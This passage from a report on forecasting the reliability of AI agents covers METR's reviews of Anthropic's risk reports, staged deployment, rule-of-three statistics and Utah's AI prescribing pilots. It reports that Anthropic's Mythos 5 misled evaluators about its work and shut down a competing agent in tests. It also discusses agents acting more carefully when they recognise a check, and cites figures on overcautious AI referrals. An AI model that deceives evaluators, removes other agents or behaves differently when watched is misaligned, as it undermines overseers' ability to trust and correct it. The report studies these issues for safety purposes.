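Klein supports the premortem method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says showed a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons for future outcomes. The researchers found that people gave more reasons for an event when told it had definitely happened, but the additional reasons weren't necessarily correct. In a more direct test in 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other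 exercises, such as listing its weaknesses.

Lowering confidence in a plan improves a forecast only if the confidence was too high. That study did not establish whether the plan would have worked, so it cannot show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. The instruction to look for bugs leaves the same doubt, because it lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad patches. A premortem is more useful for the list of possible failures it produces. For example, a utility that plans to run copies of one agent at 20 substations might list the risk that all of them misread the same faulty weather feed, and then test for that before deployment.

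### What an outside review can add

Participants in a premortem already know the plan and often want it to go ahead. Outside reviewers have less to lose from a bad verdict. The most detailed public examples of outside review for AI are METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports assessing its own models. These concern catastrophic harm from the models in general rather than control of power or cloud systems, but the developer's forecast has the same form, that these agents are unlikely to do serious damage.

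In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), that forecast rests on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if it existed. (Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers and users intend.) The report lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also contains Claude's review of the assessment. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In controlled tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

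In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

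Knowing why the risk is low is more useful than simple agreement that it is low. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the forecast will become outdated as they become more capable, whereas it might last longer if the safeguards were the reason. An operator who read only the rating would not know which reason applied, or when to reassess the risk.

METR has several times agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low, but with reservations. In a March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called several supporting claims weak. METR based its agreement partly on the model's weeks of use without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) accepted that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. METR's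 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but added that they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Repeated agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. A few weeks without a catastrophe would be very likely whether the chance of one was 1% or 0.01%, so that record can't show which figure is right. The reviewers also depend on the developer for most of their evidence. If Anthropic's tests miss a fault, METR may miss it for the same reason.

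How much a reviewer can correct a forecast depends on what information they can access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version would therefore have made a more favourable forecast.

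Giving reviewers more access can leave readers with less evidence they can check. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the October review but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared far more data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what it couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its reading of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

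The exchange can also improve the forecast before publication. During the first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both sides revised their documents several times. But a reviewer who has helped to shape a forecast is no longer independent of it. A utility that commissions a review could ask the reviewers to write down their own probability of serious harm before they see the vendor's, and to include that first figure in the published review. The utility could then score both forecasts against what the agent does.

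## Testing forecasts through staged deployment

An operator can test forecasts while little is at stake by widening an agent's authority in steps. Each step tests a different forecast, and the operator takes it only if the results so far are good. After a bad result, the operator returns the agent to an earlier step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach, called staged deployment, for AI agents.

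| Step | What it tests | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test bed: the agent controls a simulator or isolated equipment | Whether the agent can do the task and cope with faults the testers chose | How it handles conditions nobody thought to include |
| Shadow operation: the agent sees live data, but software only records its proposals | What the agent chooses under real conditions | How the system reacts to the agent |
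| Human-approved actions | Whether the proposals that people approve work | What the agent would do without a reviewer |
| Small live share: the agent acts alone on a few cases | How the system reacts to single actions | What happens when many copies act at once |
| Wider authority | Effects that appear only at scale | Failures too rare to have happened yet |

### What each step adds

Oak Ridge National Laboratory divides the first step into several. T&D World's *Advancing Energy Management with ORNL's Grid Research Innovation and Development Center* describes how the laboratory's engineers start with simulations, then use real hardware at up to 13,800 volts. Next they move to a section of the laboratory's campus grid that carries real customers' loads but has a single connection, which engineers can cut. Oak Ridge is now testing a control platform that a utility plans to install at its own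 test site in 2027. Steven Campbell, the technical lead for the field tests, says that with laboratory emulation "there's always the possibility of overlooking something".

Idaho National Laboratory has a programme for testing AI on a real grid, the transmission network that serves its site. Engineers can isolate a section and let a test fail without cutting power to the public.

Shadow operation replaces the test bed's invented conditions with real ones, but it tests only the first action of any sequence. Suppose an agent plans to relieve an overloaded power line with five switching actions. It proposes the first, but the operators don't carry it out. Five minutes later the agent sees a grid without that change, so nobody learns whether its second action would have been sensible. Shadow operation also doesn't show how people would react to the agent's advice. A traffic agent could recommend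 an empty side road for months, and the road would stay empty because no driver received the recommendation.

When people approve the agent's actions, the system reacts to those actions, but the results measure the agent and its reviewers together. If the agent proposes a harmful change in 2% of cases and reviewers catch nine in ten of them, harm occurs in 0.2% of cases, a tenth of the rate without reviewers.

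In a small live share, the agent handles some real cases without a reviewer. If the operator picks those cases at random, the remaining cases also provide the comparison group that forecasts of interventions usually lack. But a small share produces evidence slowly. If engineers' restarts fail 1% of the time and the agent's fail 2%, the operator needs about 2,300 restarts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent handles ten restarts a day, that takes over seven months. Even then, the operator will not have seen problems that arise at larger scale, such as the instability in RAND's simulated grid or the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars.

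### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults, such as a sensor failure or a server crash, and watch how the system responds. To test an agent, they might delay its data, feed it a false reading or disable one of its tools.

In a 2007 test that did not involve AI, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory repeatedly opened and closed a circuit breaker out of step with the grid until the diesel generator it connected shook, smoked and failed. Opening and closing a breaker are ordinary commands, but their timing caused the damage. A rule that restricted which commands an agent could send, but not when, would not have protected the generator.

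Fault injection can also target the model itself. In April 2026 the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced Mjölnir, a test bed where utilities and vendors can upload AI models that support grid operations. According to *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026), Mjölnir measures how likely a model is to behave unsafely, expose private data or degrade when something fails or an attacker interferes.

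Such tests find faults but don't directly show how often the faults will matter. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability in use, using an old study of nine large IBM software products as an example. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

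An operator can turn fault-injection results into a forecast by weighting each condition by how often it occurs in real use:

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of real actions that take place under condition $i$, and $p_i$ is the failure rate under that condition. Suppose an agent fails 25 of 500 tests with a faulty sensor and none of 500 tests with working sensors, for an overall test failure rate of 2.5%. If sensors are faulty during only one real action in 1,000, they contribute 0.001 × 5%, or 0.005%, to the failure rate in use. The larger uncertainty is then about the failure rate with working sensors, even though the agent failed none of those tests.

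### The rule of three

A record without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does rule out high rates. If each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

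The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Those two numbers match the stages of a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026. An app from Nolla Health scores acne from photographs of a patient's face and chooses a prescription treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that for the first 100 patients, a physician must check each prescription before the app sends it. The app then prescribes on its own for another 400 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*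 (2026) puts the second stage at 500 patients, which would lower the final bound from 0.6% to 0.5%.

These bounds hold only if the physicians find no errors, but the app can advance even if they find some. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app's prescriptions must agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a case in which it should refer an unsuitable patient to a physician.

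If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 10%, not 3%. An app with a true disagreement rate of 8% would still pass this part of the test 18% of the time. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. An app with exactly 96% agreement would fail about one time in five, so the test can err in either direction.

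The strength of the hard-stop condition depends on how many unsuitable patients apply. If five of the first 100 applicants are unsuitable and the app catches all five, the upper bound on the share it would miss is still 45%. If it catches 25 out of 25, the bound is still 11%. A utility testing whether its agent refuses dangerous switching requests would have the same difficulty, because only the dangerous requests count as trials.

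Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, was confident before these results came in. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, he cites more than 10,000 earlier test cases and calls the pilot "just a chance to do it live". Ten thousand cases would put an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate only if they were independent and error-free, and 96% agreement is not error-free. The earlier cases are also a good guide only if live patients resemble them.

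Results from Doctronic, another Utah company, show why the carry-over is uncertain. Its AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that before the pilot, the AI had matched physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it proposed, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An operator who had used the urgent-care result to forecast agreement on renewals would have been about eight points too high. This gap doesn't measure anyone's overconfidence, because treating an urgent case and renewing an old prescription are different tasks.

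In the other 9% of cases, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Some of the original 9% therefore reflects disagreement among physicians. But counting a renewal as appropriate when either physician accepts it also favours the AI. If two physicians each independently accept half of all inappropriate renewals, 75% of those renewals will have at least one physician's approval.

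In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Department of Commerce tells companies running AI pilots to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and, as a baseline, how often they disagree with each other, together with the results that triggered each new stage. The department also adjusts the size of the stages. In a pilot by the company Legion, it requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, so Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

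### Failures too rare to test for

An operator of a power grid might want no more than one serious failure in 10,000 actions. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets that limit takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. An agent that intervenes 50 times a day would need 600 days. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

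The agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent whose true failure rate just meets the target of one in 10,000 actions has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 actions without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true failure rate has to be about one in 134,000.

Researchers on vehicles and aircraft have long had to do the same calculation. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers in the United States. Human drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet has since driven almost that far, but a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

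Aircraft controls have far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

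Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only about 16 days. Some planning agents are close to this case, since a utility might request a maintenance schedule once a month. But the quick tests have to run in a simulator, so they miss any conditions the simulator leaves out.

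Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ trials without a failure, the chance that the next $m$ will also be free of failures is

$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

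When $m$ equals $n$, this probability is about one half, so 500 error-free prescriptions would give only an even chance that the next 500 will also be error-free. For a 90% chance of no failures in the next 10,000 actions, an operator would need about 90,000 earlier actions without a failure. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that assessors can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

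### Why trials count for less than they seem

All these calculations treat the trials as independent and the future as similar to the past. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly on infrastructure. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

Restarts on the same day share the same traffic, software versions and network faults. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

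$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. Suppose an agent makes 100 restarts a day for 300 days, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. The 30,000 restarts then provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones. As a rough guide, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. If the restarts on any given day always succeed or fail together, the operator effectively has only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1%.

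Updates further reduce the number of actions that count as evidence, because a change to the model, tools or environment can invalidate earlier results. If a vendor replaces the model every three months and the agent acts 100 times a day, each version completes about 9,000 actions. Operators therefore cannot establish from one version's record alone that it fails less than once in 3,000 actions. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget on the Utah pilots, warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

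An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it can tell that someone will check its work in 90% of reviewed cases, and takes more care in them. Then only 50 of 500 reviewed actions show how it behaves when it doesn't expect a check, and the bound rises from 0.6% to 6%. Operators can reduce this problem by giving the agent the same instructions and tools at every stage, and by choosing which actions to review only after the agent has committed to them.

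### Limits and rollback as substitutes for prediction

Since testing can't rule out rare failures, an operator can try to make them cheap instead. Let $L$ be the average loss when an action fails, and $h$ the average loss per action that the operator will accept. After $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$, so the expected loss per action is below $3L/n$. The operator therefore needs

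$$n\ge\frac{3L}{h}$$

Cutting the loss from a failure by 90% also cuts the required number of trials by 90%. The table assumes that an operator accepts an average loss of one customer-minute (one customer without service for one minute) per action. An uncorrected failure causes a loss of 10,000 customer-minutes, compared with 100 for one that software reverses immediately.

| Safeguard | Average loss from a failure | Failure-free trials needed |
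|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Automatic rollback that works 90% of the time | 1,090 | About 3,300 |
| Automatic rollback that works 99% of the time | 199 | About 600 |
| A hard limit that caps the loss at 100 | 100 | 300 |

Even a rollback that fails one time in a hundred accounts for half of the remaining loss in the third row. Showing that it works 99% of the time takes about 300 successful rollbacks. Fault injection can produce those in days, whereas waiting for real failures might take years.

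Nolla's pilot limits the app to eight medicines, all of them creams, gels or similar products for the skin. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A wrong prescription matters much less under this limit than it would if the app could prescribe any drug, so a bound of 0.6% may be good enough.

The program that enforces limits on the agent also has to work, but it is easier to test than the agent. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that many programs embedded in equipment are small enough for engineers to run millions of tests. Three million independent tests without a failure would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per test at about one in a million.

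Good design can add evidence that testing alone can't provide. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe how an assessor can combine confidence that a program has no faults at all with a record of failure-free use. Suppose the assessor gives a small limiting program a probability $\theta$ of being free of faults, and it has handled 500 demands correctly. If it does have faults, let $x$ be its chance of surviving 500 demands. The chance that it survives the next 500 is at least

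$$\min_{0\le x\le 1}\;\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)\,x^2}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,x}$$

With $\theta$ at 90%, this worst case is 97%, compared with about 50% for the assessor who started with no view. Engineers can sometimes justify such confidence for a few hundred lines of code that compare a command with a limit, but it would be very hard to justify for a large language model.

Restricting an agent can cause delays and worse results. Doctronic's AI passed 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, so about nine requests in every hundred waited for a doctor unnecessarily. Utah's officials called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. In RAND's simulated grid, limiting AI-enabled players to small changes avoided the worst outcome but kept the grid far from its best outcome. A cloud agent that may restart only one server at a time,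 at two minutes each, would take about 33 hours to restart a thousand. During a large outage, that delay could do more harm than the mistakes the restriction prevents.

Rollback also works only for changes that software can undo. An agent can restore an old configuration in seconds, but not deleted data that nobody backed up, and restarting a grid after a blackout takes hours. The harm from removing spare capacity may appear long after an automatic check has approved the change. For such actions, the operator still needs a good forecast or a person's approval.

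### Whether staged rollouts catch failures early

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance that a stage reveals at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$, which depends steeply on $p$.

| True failure rate | Caught within 100 trials | Caught within 500 | Caught within 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
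| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 95% |

This assumes that somebody checks every result. In the last stage of Nolla's pilot, physicians may check as few as one prescription in ten. On average, the app would then make ten errors for each one they saw. If an update caused five errors a month, physicians would have a 41% chance of finding at least one in the first month.

Published cases fit the pattern in the table. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world without first testing it on a small group, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Even if only one in ten of the computers that received the update crashed, a first group of 100 would almost certainly have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

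Google Cloud's staged rollout missed the fault that caused its outage of 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, engineers began releasing new code for checking customers' requests in late May, one region at a time. Nothing went wrong during the rollout because no request used the faulty part of the code. Then someone added a policy with blank fields, which the system copied to every region within seconds rather than in stages, and the code crashed everywhere. Agents could fail in the same way if an operator introduces them one substation at a time but later sends all the copies a new instruction, or a faulty weather feed, at once.

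Doctronic's first stage worked in one respect, since physicians could ask for more information before a patient received a doubtful renewal. But not every correction came from the planned checks. HealthDay reported that Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list after the state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it. Nolla met with the board before starting its own pilot, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews.

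We can't tell from these few cases how often staging works, because companies have little reason to announce the faults they catch early. Operators could correct for this by publishing every rollout they stopped or reversed, along with the stage at which they noticed the problem and how many actions the agent had taken by then.
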